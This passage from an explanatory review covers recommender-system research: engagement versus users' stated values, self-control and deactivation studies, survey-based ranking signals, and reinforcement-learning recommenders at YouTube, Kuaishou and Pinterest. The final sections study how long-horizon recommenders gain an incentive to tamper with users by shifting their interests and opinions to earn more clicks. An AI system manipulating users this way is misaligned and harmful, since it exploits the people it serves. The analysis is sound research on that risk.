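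A later study suggests that part of the mismatch comes from the values X's algorithm promotes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model trained on human ratings to identify the values expressed in posts in the users' feeds. They compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.30 for posts by accounts people followed, and −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted when choosing among those posts.

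People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans. Their replies matched much less well, averaging −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to disagree, and an algorithm that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more posts they disagree with. The formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and X's newer weights still give a reply ten times the weight of a like.

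This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The engagement data include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs causal testing. The mismatch was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. Some of the mismatch may therefore reflect the politics of the posts that circulate on X rather than anything common to all engagement ranking.

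### Self-control and the effects of quitting

People can also show what they want by trying to change their own behavior. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this in a 2020 randomized experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). The experiment covered six platforms, according to their 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*.

The economists temporarily paid people to use social media less. People kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming, so using it today makes people want to use it more later. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time. These limits substantially reduced use, even though a person who always does what they think best would have no reason to set them.

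From these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They used an economic model to calculate how much people would use social media without these problems, so the figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. It covers everything people do in the apps, including messaging friends, so it doesn't show how much use comes from recommendations.

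As a rough illustration, suppose that 31% of the items in the two-selves example are unwanted. With five wanted items, there are about 2.2 unwanted ones, which lower welfare from 10 to about 7.8. The user overuses the service but still gains a lot from it, so a large amount of unwanted use doesn't by itself show that people would be better off without the app.

The experiment also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This weakens the safeguard in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where people quit once a service does them more harm than good. A user who expects four unwanted items will open the app expecting a net benefit of 6. If the feed delivers 11.5 of them, the user loses 1.5 and may make the same mistake the next evening.

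Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether give some idea of its overall effect on mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomized experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. In each, one group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and a control group did so for only the first week. A combined index of self-reported happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for people who deactivated Facebook and 0.041 SD for those who deactivated Instagram, relative to the controls.

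These effects are small, since a change of 0.060 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 account for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect, so some groups may have changed more than the average. The weeks before an election may also be an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook. Deactivating an account removes everything on the platform, including friends' photographs and event invitations, and not only the ranking algorithm, so the experiments can't show what a different ranking would have done.

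People in both experiments felt slightly better without apps they had been choosing to use. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the apps make the average adult miserable, or with the idea that hours of voluntary use are evidence of a large benefit, at least to mood.

### The case for trusting behavior

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers. People may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and their answers may not predict what they do. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then enjoy watching football every night.

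Ranking by behavior also keeps people on a service. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with 18 people from industry and academia, including representatives of seven large platforms. When researchers gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Several platforms reported that such losses lasted for months or years. If ranked feeds mainly served people things they regretted, one would expect the gap to shrink as people tired of those feeds.

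Removing a platform's ranking can make a feed worse. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds increased the share of material from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds used quality filters as well as engagement predictions, so these figures don't show that engagement ranking alone favors reliable sources.

Twitter users could also switch off the ranked timeline, and only between one and ten percent did. This is weak evidence that people like it, because few people change any setting. Massachusetts's 2023 lawsuit against Meta quotes an internal document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned the option on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. People's preferences presumably didn't differ that much between the two cases, so most of the difference must come from the default.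 According to other documents quoted in the lawsuit, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications. The experiment with defaults is hard to dismiss, even though the state chose which extracts to quote and they aren't findings by a court.

The evidence on self-control also complicates the argument that behavior shows what people want, because setting a limit is also behavior. Someone who sets a thirty-minute limit at breakfast and overrides it at eleven at night has made two conflicting choices, and a company can't respect both. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the earlier choice because it is more considered. A defender of the later one could reply that by eleven the person knows how good the videos are. More behavioral data can show how often people set limits and whether they keep using them, but it can't settle which choice should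 count.

### Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

Even if a company decides to rely on what people say, it can't ask them about every post. It has to use a few answers to predict the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a method that five of the seven platforms at their workshop were already using:

1. The company shows a question about an item to a small random sample of the people who see it. Facebook has asked whether a post was worth people's time, and Instagram whether a reel was entertaining or funny.
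2. Engineers train a model to predict the answers from information about the item, the user and the user's engagement.
3. The system predicts an answer for every candidate item, including the many items nobody was asked about.
4. The prediction goes into the weighted sum that ranks the feed, alongside the predicted likes, clicks and watch time.

YouTube said in 2021 that it predicts potential survey responses for everyone. Meta recently added a similar survey-based model to Facebook Reels.

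The random sample is an advantage over engagement data, much of which comes from a minority of very active users. But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the answers and were close to guesses for any single post.

A weak prediction can still improve a whole feed, because the system chooses from many candidates. If the predictions and answers follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.2, the top tenth of items by predicted answer will average about 0.35 SD above the mean on actual answers. Some of the error comes from people responding carelessly or changing their minds, so the prediction may track their settled opinions somewhat better than the correlation suggests. The model can be more accurate for some topics or people than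 for others, and a company may have to collect extra answers where the model is less accurate.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants often got different answers when they asked respondents whether a post made them angry and whether it would make people angry. It was hard to get ratings below four on a five-point scale, and so many posts are "worth your time" that the question barely separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding."

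Companies can also choose a survey question for the result it produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can look for an innocuous wording that justifies demoting something controversial. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey made the company's own judgment look like it came from users.

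Some tests have had useful results. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict what people would dislike, using their clicks on the small X that dismisses a post. People became 3.3% more likely to call posts worth their time, and viral inflammatory material fell by 8–10%. People rarely click the X, but doing so takes almost no effort, and they may express their dislikes more honestly that way than in a survey.

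Companies find it much harder to tell whether such changes make people happier overall. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change intended to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and those who had gone six months without it. According to an internal Facebook document, measures of how people felt about the company were too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

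The deactivation experiments help explain these results. If leaving Facebook for several extra weeks improves people's emotional state by only 0.060 SD, a better ranking would probably do less. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect a quarter that size, 0.015 SD, a company would need about 70,000 survey responses in each group. A null result from a smaller test would be only weak evidence that the ranking had no effect. Even a real average effect of 0.015 SD could consist of a large benefit to a few vulnerable people and nothing for everyone else. Platforms have had more success with narrow goals, such as reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers.

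Since companies can rarely measure well-being directly, they tend to judge survey signals by retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. When a signal improves retention, the company and the user both gain, so there is little reason not to use it.

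But keeping only the survey-based signals that raise retention limits what they can correct. The user whose welfare has fallen from 10 to 1 still opens the app every time. A survey might reveal the problem, and a signal based on it would shorten the user's sessions. But because the signal couldn't make the user return more often, the company would discard it. The company would end up using surveys to fix only the problems that drive people away, and not those that people put up with.

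### Rewarding a recommender for letting people go

A company could instead build a recommender with an explicit reward for ending sessions. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated such a recommender in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. It has two modules. PutIn receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. PutOut receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use is prolonged. Each module keeps a running average of the rewards from its options, weighted toward recent results so that it can follow changes in the user's preferences.

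The simulated users also have two selves, although both of them learn. A habitual part repeats whatever has paid off before, and a planning part works out where each action will lead. The value the user puts on an action is a weighted average of the two:

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

A user with a low β acts mainly from habit. Users can look after their well-being, wait, or go on social media, where a short visit has a 50% chance of turning into a long one with harmful aftereffects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and classified behavior as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain.

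They compared their design with a recommender made of two PutIn modules, which only maximized engagement. Under that recommender, users who found most content addictive usually became addicted, while users who found most content harmless gradually left the platform. Few of either kind settled into balanced use. Replacing one PutIn with a PutOut produced more balanced behavior, but many users eventually stopped using the service. Results were steadier when PutIn learned more slowly, which gave PutOut time to discourage long sessions before they became a habit. The best version let both modules learn from every interaction. It substantially reduced addiction in every type of user, kept more of them in moderate use, and still worked when the researchers increased the number of content options from 4 to 16.

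The researchers describe this as reducing addiction without sacrificing engagement, but their short paper gives no figures for either. They also built the harm of long sessions into the simulated world, so PutOut could be rewarded for preventing long sessions without identifying which ones were harmful. A real service would have to distinguish someone who is stuck from someone who is enjoying a long film, but PutOut's reward treats the two alike. A company might accept shorter sessions in exchange for users who stay for years, but it is unlikely to deploy a recommender that drives many users away, as one version of PutOut did.

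## Training for return visits and long-run value

A company that wants people to keep using its service for years can train its recommender on more than their immediate response to each item. Reinforcement learning allows this by crediting a recommendation with rewards that arrive later. YouTube, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou have all tested such systems on live users. The systems differ in which later events count as rewards and how long after a recommendation those events can occur.

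### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and rewards described earlier, plus transitions, the rules for how a state and an action lead to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past.

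*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for a video feed. The state is a list of numbers summarizing the user's interests, together with the last few recommended videos and the user's response to each. The action is the choice of the next video. When the user responds, the system moves to the next state by adding the new video and response and dropping the oldest pair. The process ends when the user leaves.

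A myopic ranker could use the same states, actions and rewards but would ignore the transitions between states. A learner with a longer horizon accounts for them because some states lead to more reward than others. Exits matter especially because they end the session, and with it any reward from later videos.

One way to take this into account is to estimate the value of each action, Q(s, a). This is the total discounted reward the learner can expect if it shows item a in state s and chooses well afterwards. It satisfies

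Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × (highest Q available in the next state) ]

Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest trained a neural network to satisfy this equation. A learner has to try many actions to find out which are good, which would mean showing real people many bad videos, so they trained the network on simulated users. An existing model of immediate feedback generated the simulated users' responses. The reward was the predicted probability that the user would save the video, and γ was 0.75, which gives a horizon of about four videos.

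They then tested the system on 40 million users against a policy that always showed the video with the highest predicted chance of a save. Both policies were optimized for saves, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the longer horizon. People saved 3.69% more videos under the long-horizon policy, watched 8.85% more, and watched 15.81% more for at least ten seconds.

Watching rose more than saving, so saves per video watched fell by about 5%. The whole gain in saves came from people watching more videos. Increasing viewing is a sensible strategy for the learner, because each extra video is another chance of a save, but the gain doesn't show that the recommendations became more worth saving. The gains would also have been smaller against a ranker that combined predictions of saves, viewing and other responses, as most commercial systems do.

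### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

YouTube used a different method, REINFORCE, which adjusts the recommender's choices directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the models that proposed candidate videos to YouTube's ranker. A recurrent neural network updates a summary of the user, the state s, after each event. The model then assigns a probability π(a|s) to each video a in a catalogue of millions, and these probabilities add up to 1.

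For each recommendation in the logs, YouTube added up the discounted reward over the following 4–10 hours. Call this total R. A video that the user didn't click on had an immediate reward of zero. Training then moved the model's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log π(a|s)

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises log π(a|s) fastest. Every rewarded recommendation therefore pushes up the probability of the video shown, and a larger R gives a bigger push. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, videos with weak pushes lose probability to those with strong ones. A three-minute video followed by an hour of further viewing gets credit for the hour, even if the user would have watched for an hour anyway. Only an average over many users can separate the viewing a video caused from the viewing that would have happened without it.

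#### Correcting for old logs

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained chose the videos in the data, but YouTube's logs came from earlier versions of the model and from other recommenders. If those systems showed a mediocre video very often, it would fill more of the logs, and training would repeatedly raise its probability of being recommended.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, each earning a reward equal to its number. The old policy favors the worst items, choosing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. After training, the new policy chooses each item with probability proportional to b(a) × r(a), where b(a) is the probability that the old policy shows item a and r(a) is the item's reward. It chooses items 5 and 6 with probability 13.6% each, but item 10, the best, with probability only 4.5%. Its average reward is 5.5, the same as choosing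 at random.

The remedy is to multiply each push by the ratio

π(a|s) / b(a|s)

Off-policy correction weights each recommendation by π/b, the new policy's probability of making it divided by the old policy's. A recommendation that the new policy would make three times as often as the old one therefore counts three times. On average the old probabilities cancel, since b × (π/b) × r = π × r, where r is the reward, so the new policy learns from the reward it would earn itself. With this correction, the learner in the example chooses item 10 every time.

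YouTube had to approximate the correction. It could not record the probabilities used by all its other recommenders, so Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the network to estimate b from the logs. An exact correction would also multiply by a ratio for every later recommendation that contributed to R. Such products vary enormously, since ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58 and ten of 0.5 to about 0.001. Chen and colleagues kept only the first ratio and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, probably because a few videos that had done well by luck dominated the training.

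Keeping only one ratio limits how well the model can judge long-run value. The credit for a video includes what happened after it, and older recommenders chose many of the later videos. The model therefore learns which videos lead to good sessions when those older systems choose what comes next. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) keep several of the later ratios in a music recommender with γ = 0.9. This raised their estimate of the reward per session, but they used recorded data and did not test the system on live listeners.

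#### Recommending a page instead of one video

YouTube shows several videos at once, and the best page is not simply the best video plus whatever happens to come next. Chen and colleagues treat a page as K independent draws from π, with duplicates removed. The probability that a given video appears on it is

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

Training on α instead of π multiplies each corrected gradient update by K(1 − π)^(K−1). For K = 16, the value YouTube used, this multiplier falls from 16 at π = 0 to 0 at π = 1.

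| Probability in one draw | Chance of appearing on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

The top-K correction strongly raises the probability of a good video that the model rarely proposes. Once the video is almost certain to appear, the correction does little to raise its probability further, which leaves room for other videos. Chen and colleagues tested this on a second set of ten items, with rewards of 10, 9 and eight 1s, and two items shown per page. The ordinary correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, while the top-K correction divided it between the two good ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the split at roughly 0.6 to 0.4, based on values read off the published chart.

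The formula assumes that a user interacts with at most one item on the page and that items do not affect each other's value. Neither assumption quite holds when someone watches two similar videos in a row, but without them there would be too many possible pages to evaluate.

#### What YouTube gained

Chen and colleagues tested the changes in sequence. First, they drew some recommendations at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely videos. Training on this data raised viewing time by 0.07%. Next, the off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but viewing time did not change significantly. Finally, the top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%.

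Chen and colleagues describe both corrections as improving people's experience, but they relied on the number of videos in one test and viewing time in the other. The logs alone don't show which measure better reflects that experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also points out that the gains can't be added together, because each new version became the control for the next test.

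A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues used the same reward for the test and control models in every experiment. The results therefore show the benefit of learning properly from old logs, but not what YouTube gained by counting 4–10 hours of later activity instead of only the response to the current video. The tests ran for several days and the published results concern viewing, so the paper also doesn't show whether people came back more often.

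### Training on the time until the next visit

Kuaishou made the return visit part of the reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, measured the time between a user's last request in one session and first request in the next. A shorter time means the user opens the app more often.

Existing models predict eight kinds of response to each video, including watch time, likes, comments and visits to the creator's page. At every request, Kuaishou's learner picks a weight between 0 and 4 for each kind of response, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums of predictions. X's engineers set such weights by hand, but Kuaishou's learner can choose different ones for different people and change them within a session.

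If g_1 is the gap after the present session, g_2 the gap after the next, and so on, the learner tries to minimize

g_1 + γg_2 + γ²g_3 + …

Cai and colleagues discount only between sessions, so the gap at the end of a session keeps its full weight throughout that session. A discount of 0.95 at every request would have reduced that weight to about 8% at the start of a fifty-request session. With γ = 0.95, the horizon is about 20 sessions, or roughly a week for someone who opens the app three times a day.

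#### Making a noisy, delayed signal usable

People come back for many reasons unrelated to what they saw, such as a holiday or a major news event. To reduce this noise, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict each gap between visits, then divided the actual gap by the predicted one. A person expected back in 10 hours who returns after 5 gets a score of 0.5, and lower scores are better. They capped the score at 3 so that a very long absence could not dominate training.

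They also trained separate policies for heavy and light users. Heavy users return quickly whatever the app shows them, and their frequent visits would otherwise supply most of the data.

Return time is still hard to learn from because the system observes it only once per session, often hours later, and can't tell which videos helped. Cai and colleagues therefore also gave the learner immediate rewards for seconds watched and interactions such as likes. They added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, to encourage exploration. Kuaishou's live system still trained on watch time, with return time and the immediate rewards given equal numerical weights in the training objective.

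#### Simulated and live results

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon in a simulator they built from public Kuaishou logs. They trained a simple version of the learner on return times alone, once with γ = 0, which counts only the gap after the current session, and once with γ = 0.9. Raising γ to 0.9 reduced the average time until the next visit by about an hour, from 2.001 to 1.961 days, and raised next-day retention from 0.596 to 0.601. The full system reduced the average time to 1.892 days. These figures depend on how well the simulator reproduces how people decide to return.

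The live test compared the new system with a widely used method that automatically searches for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, the new system had increased app openings by 0.45%, daily active users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053%, and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues report that retention changes as small as 0.01% are statistically significant on a platform of this size.

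The gains in daily users and retention grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply, so a two-week test would have measured much smaller gains. The delay may have come partly from the learner, which kept training throughout, and partly from users forming habits. The live test changed both the learning method and the objective, so it can't show how much of the gain came from looking further ahead.

A later Kuaishou system, described by Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, focuses on the relationship between a viewer and a particular creator. It counts each interaction between the two as a step, even if the viewer receives many other recommendations before the next one. The rewards are clicks, substantial views, follows and paid gifts. Clicks occur in about 3% of the training examples and gifts in only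 0.01%, so the system uses the more common signals to help it learn about the rarer ones.

Because the intervals between interactions are long and Kuaishou keeps a limited history for each user, the researchers could match consecutive interactions only 47% of the time. They trained another model to predict the state at the pair's next interaction, so that training could use even a pair's first interaction. They report that live use increased user engagement, benefits to creators and platform revenue. Because the rewards include gifts, the long-run value in this system is partly the money viewers spend.

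### How Pinterest chose its proxy rewards

Training a recommender on return visits is slow because the system has to wait for people to come back, and most of the reasons they return remain unknown. An alternative is to train on a proxy reward, an early and frequent signal that stands in for a late, rare outcome. It is hard to find signals that predict the outcome and don't just reflect heavy use of the app that day.

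*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest analysis of people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a chosen day. The researchers recorded what each person did on that day and found that about 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks.

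The researchers built about a thousand combined measures from 174 measures of activity, such as saves, clicks and searches. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who would become a regular user. Its AUC was 0.65–0.70, which means it would score a person who became a regular user above one who didn't 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to suggest which signals to test live, but not to predict one person's behavior reliably.

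Whether clicks predicted more or less later use depended on how they were measured. Suppose someone normally sees 100 Pins and clicks on 5, but on the chosen day sees 400 and clicks on 12. Their clicks have more than doubled, but their click rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. Wang and colleagues found that clicks were associated with more later use when they scored raw activity against each person's usual level, but with less when they compared rates per Pin seen. Light browsing across many topics showed the same reversal. Saves, serious exploration of several topics, and moving from one Pin to related Pins predicted more use under both methods.

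Two further analyses suggested why. After someone had opened a Pin on the home feed and saved it, the session continued for an average of 7.8 feed views, compared with 4.45 from the home feed alone. People also returned sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes, with a median return about 2.7 hours earlier than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues infer that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which in turn leads to faster return and better retention.

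They acknowledge that this evidence is observational rather than causal. Someone planning a wedding may save dozens of Pins, browse for an hour and come back the next morning, all because of the wedding. Getting other people to browse for an hour would not give them the same reason to return. The screening also covered only people who rarely used Pinterest, and the same signals may mean something different among daily users.

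#### The three families of reward

Pinterest turned the results into three kinds of reward.

The reward for deeper sessions counts valuable actions that follow a recommendation, such as saves, downloads and screenshots. If r_i is the value of the action at the i-th later step, the reward is

r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …

and the sum stops at the end of the session. If each action is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a save at the second step and a download at the fifth add up to about 1.56.

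Negative rewards apply when someone opens a Pin and leaves almost immediately, without doing anything valuable afterward. These brief looks are about as common as saves, so they provide a lot of data on what disappoints people.

The third family rewards engagement with unfamiliar interests. The system represents a person's existing interests as several clusters. A Pin counts as new if it is not close to any of them, and an engaged user's response to such a Pin gets double weight in training. This deliberately encourages users' preferences to shift towards a wider set of interests.

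Wang and colleagues add the first two kinds of reward to the outcomes the ranker predicts and include the predictions in the usual weighted sum. They do not use reinforcement learning for any of this. A prediction of later saves resembles Q because it estimates what will follow if the user sees this Pin now. But the estimate reflects the recommendations people received in the logged data, and the ranker does not plan its own later choices. The advantage is that Pinterest can add the reward to an ordinary ranker, and its engineers can prepare a new version for testing in about two days instead of three weeks.

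#### Live gains and a failed first launch

Pinterest tested the rewards on its home feed for three to four weeks. A "successful session" in these tests is one with at least one action such as a save, search or click. Core users are the more active ones.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core / other users | Time spent, core / other users |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% / +0.48% | +0.09% / +0.10% |
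| Negative | +0.16% / +0.16% | +0.46% / +0.24% |
| Unfamiliar interests | +0.10% / +0.10% | +0.16% / +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1%, which is more direct evidence of retention than the figures in the table. A similar reward in the notification system raised them by 0.11%. The reward for unfamiliar interests increased the share of weekly users engaging with two or more kinds of content by 0.18%. These comparisons were randomized, so they show that the rewards caused the changes, but not that people returned because their sessions were longer, since a reward for saves may also have brought people better Pins.

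Pinterest's first version of the negative reward, which penalized any view shorter than one second that led to no further action, proved to be a misleading proxy. Results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention fell among less active users. People also used other parts of Pinterest less, which accounted for part of the home feed's gain.

When the researchers examined less active and more active users separately, they found that less active users often went on to do something useful after looking at a Pin for half a second to a second. They lowered the threshold to half a second for these users and kept it at one second for the others. In a month-long test of the new version, people hid and reported fewer Pins, and retention trends were positive for both groups. Pinterest found the original fault only because it kept measuring after the first results looked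 good and examined less active users separately.

### Comparing the horizons

Another Pinterest system uses a proxy closer to a return visit. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained the ranker for related Pins to predict whether someone would save a Pin and then go back to it. The label counts taps on the saved Pin within about a week and sightings of it on the same day. In a two-month test with about 12 million people in each group, the new ranker raised active users by 0.10% and total time spent by 0.39%.

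The extra time seems to have come mainly from people who already used the service a lot. The number of sessions of at least five minutes rose by 0.41%, but the number of people who had such a session did not change significantly. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the link between revisiting a Pin quickly and being more active over the next month may not be causal, because active people may come back sooner anyway.

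| System | How far ahead training looks | Main reward | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Chen and colleagues) | 4–10 hours | Viewing and other activity | +0.85% viewing time, from the top-K correction |
| Kuaishou (Cai and colleagues) | About 20 sessions | Time until return, plus immediate responses | +0.2% daily users |
| Video feed (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | About 4 videos | Saves | +8.85% videos watched |
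| Related Pins (Jiang and colleagues) | About a week | Return to a saved Pin | +0.10% active users |
| Pinterest home feed (Wang and colleagues) | The rest of the session | Saves, downloads and screenshots | +0.1% weekly users |

The largest reported gain by far comes from the system with the shortest horizon, but that gain was in activity within a session and was measured against a weak alternative. Getting someone to watch another video is much easier than getting an absent user to return. Changes in the number of active users are all between 0.1% and 0.2%. On a service with 500 million users, 0.1% is about half a million more active people, which explains why companies pursue such small improvements.

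A longer training horizon also doesn't guarantee better long-run retention. Wang and colleagues used a reward that stops at the end of the session, but they chose it by looking at the following two weeks. Its effect on weekly users was about as large as the effect on active users that Jiang and colleagues got by training on returns within a week. For a company that cares only about retention, a well-chosen early signal may be nearly as good as the real outcome and much easier to learn from.

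### Glad and compulsive returns

Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but the return-time part of their reward depends only on when a person comes back. Someone who returns sooner than expected gets the same score whether she was looking forward to a favorite comedian or had deleted the app and reinstalled it a few hours later. The rewards for watch time and interactions don't depend on her reasons either.

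Saves and downloads on Pinterest are somewhat better evidence of what a person values, because they take a deliberate act. But the company chose its signals for how well they predict later use, so they can miss harms that people put up with. Survey signals have the same problem when a company keeps them only if they raise retention.

The revisit system can also undervalue Pins that have already served their purpose. Jiang and colleagues found that people often save Pins about health, parenting and crafts but are less likely to revisit them. Once the ranker favored Pins that people revisit, saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell for health and finance. People probably forgot some of the health Pins they saved and never revisited. But someone who saves a set of back exercises, learns them and never needs the Pin again leaves the same log record,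 so the ranker learns to show fewer Pins like it.

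## Why a long horizon rewards changing the user

A recommender trained on next week's clicks can score well by finding better items for its users or by changing those users into people who click more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the best way to maximize clicks is not to show people what they like but to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The forum user zdgroff (2021) quotes this passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* and asks whether any evidence supports it.

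A recommender can get more clicks from a user whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose one user clicks on half of all political posts, whichever side they come from, and another clicks on 80% of posts from one side and 20% from the other. Both click on half of a feed that mixes the two sides evenly, but once the recommender learns which side the second user prefers, it can show only that side and get clicks on 80% of posts. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who ignores every post is also predictable.

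Russell's passage doesn't mention the training horizon, but his argument depends on it, since a learner with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) gains nothing from later clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) treats Russell's concern as one about reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues also say the incentive to change users comes from long-horizon training.

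### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a formal test for whether an agent could gain reward by influencing a particular variable. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are its rewards, and structure nodes are all other variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

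In one example, a system picks a series of posts to get as many clicks as possible. It chooses them using a model of the user's opinions, which is shaped by the user's original opinions. The posts can then change the user's opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and the changed opinions.

An instrumental control incentive is the property that an agent can gain reward by influencing a given variable. To test for one, find the best policy and leave its choice in place, but replace the variable X with the value it would have taken if the agent had chosen d instead. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some such replacement changes the expected reward:

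E[U with X_d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the reward and X_d is the value that X takes after choice d.

Suppose political posts get 60 clicks per hundred from users whose opinions those posts have changed, and apolitical posts get 50. The best policy is to show political posts. The same political posts would get only 40 clicks from users with the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical posts. Because this difference in opinions changes the expected reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive over opinions. In this case the effect on opinions also determines which posts the system shows, since without it political posts would get fewer clicks than apolitical ones. If political posts got 55 clicks from users with unchanged opinions, the incentive would still exist, but the system would show political posts with or without the effect.

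Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone show whether such an incentive is possible. In a diagram with one decision, some choice of numbers creates an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Even when there is a path, the diagram doesn't show whether the real numbers create the incentive or how strong it is.

In the example, the user's original opinions affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to control them because the posts come too late to change them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that an earlier definition overstated agents' incentives by including outcomes the agents could not bring about. The test also does not account for side effects. If a feed reduces people's sleep and their sleep has no effect on clicks, the system has no incentive either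 to keep them awake or to let them sleep.

### The path through the user's interests

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw such a diagram for a recommender that makes a series of recommendations. The simplest version is an ordinary Markov decision process, whose state records recent recommendations and the user's responses. The reward depends on how the state changed, for example whether the number of clicks went up. Every path from a recommendation to a reward runs through these recorded responses, as the designers intended.

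Kasirzadeh and Evans show with an example why this version leaves something out. Alice and Bob are students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has the same record for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the user's hidden interests, with an arrow to the next recorded response. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what interests them. This creates a new path:

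recommendation → later interests → response to a later recommendation → later reward

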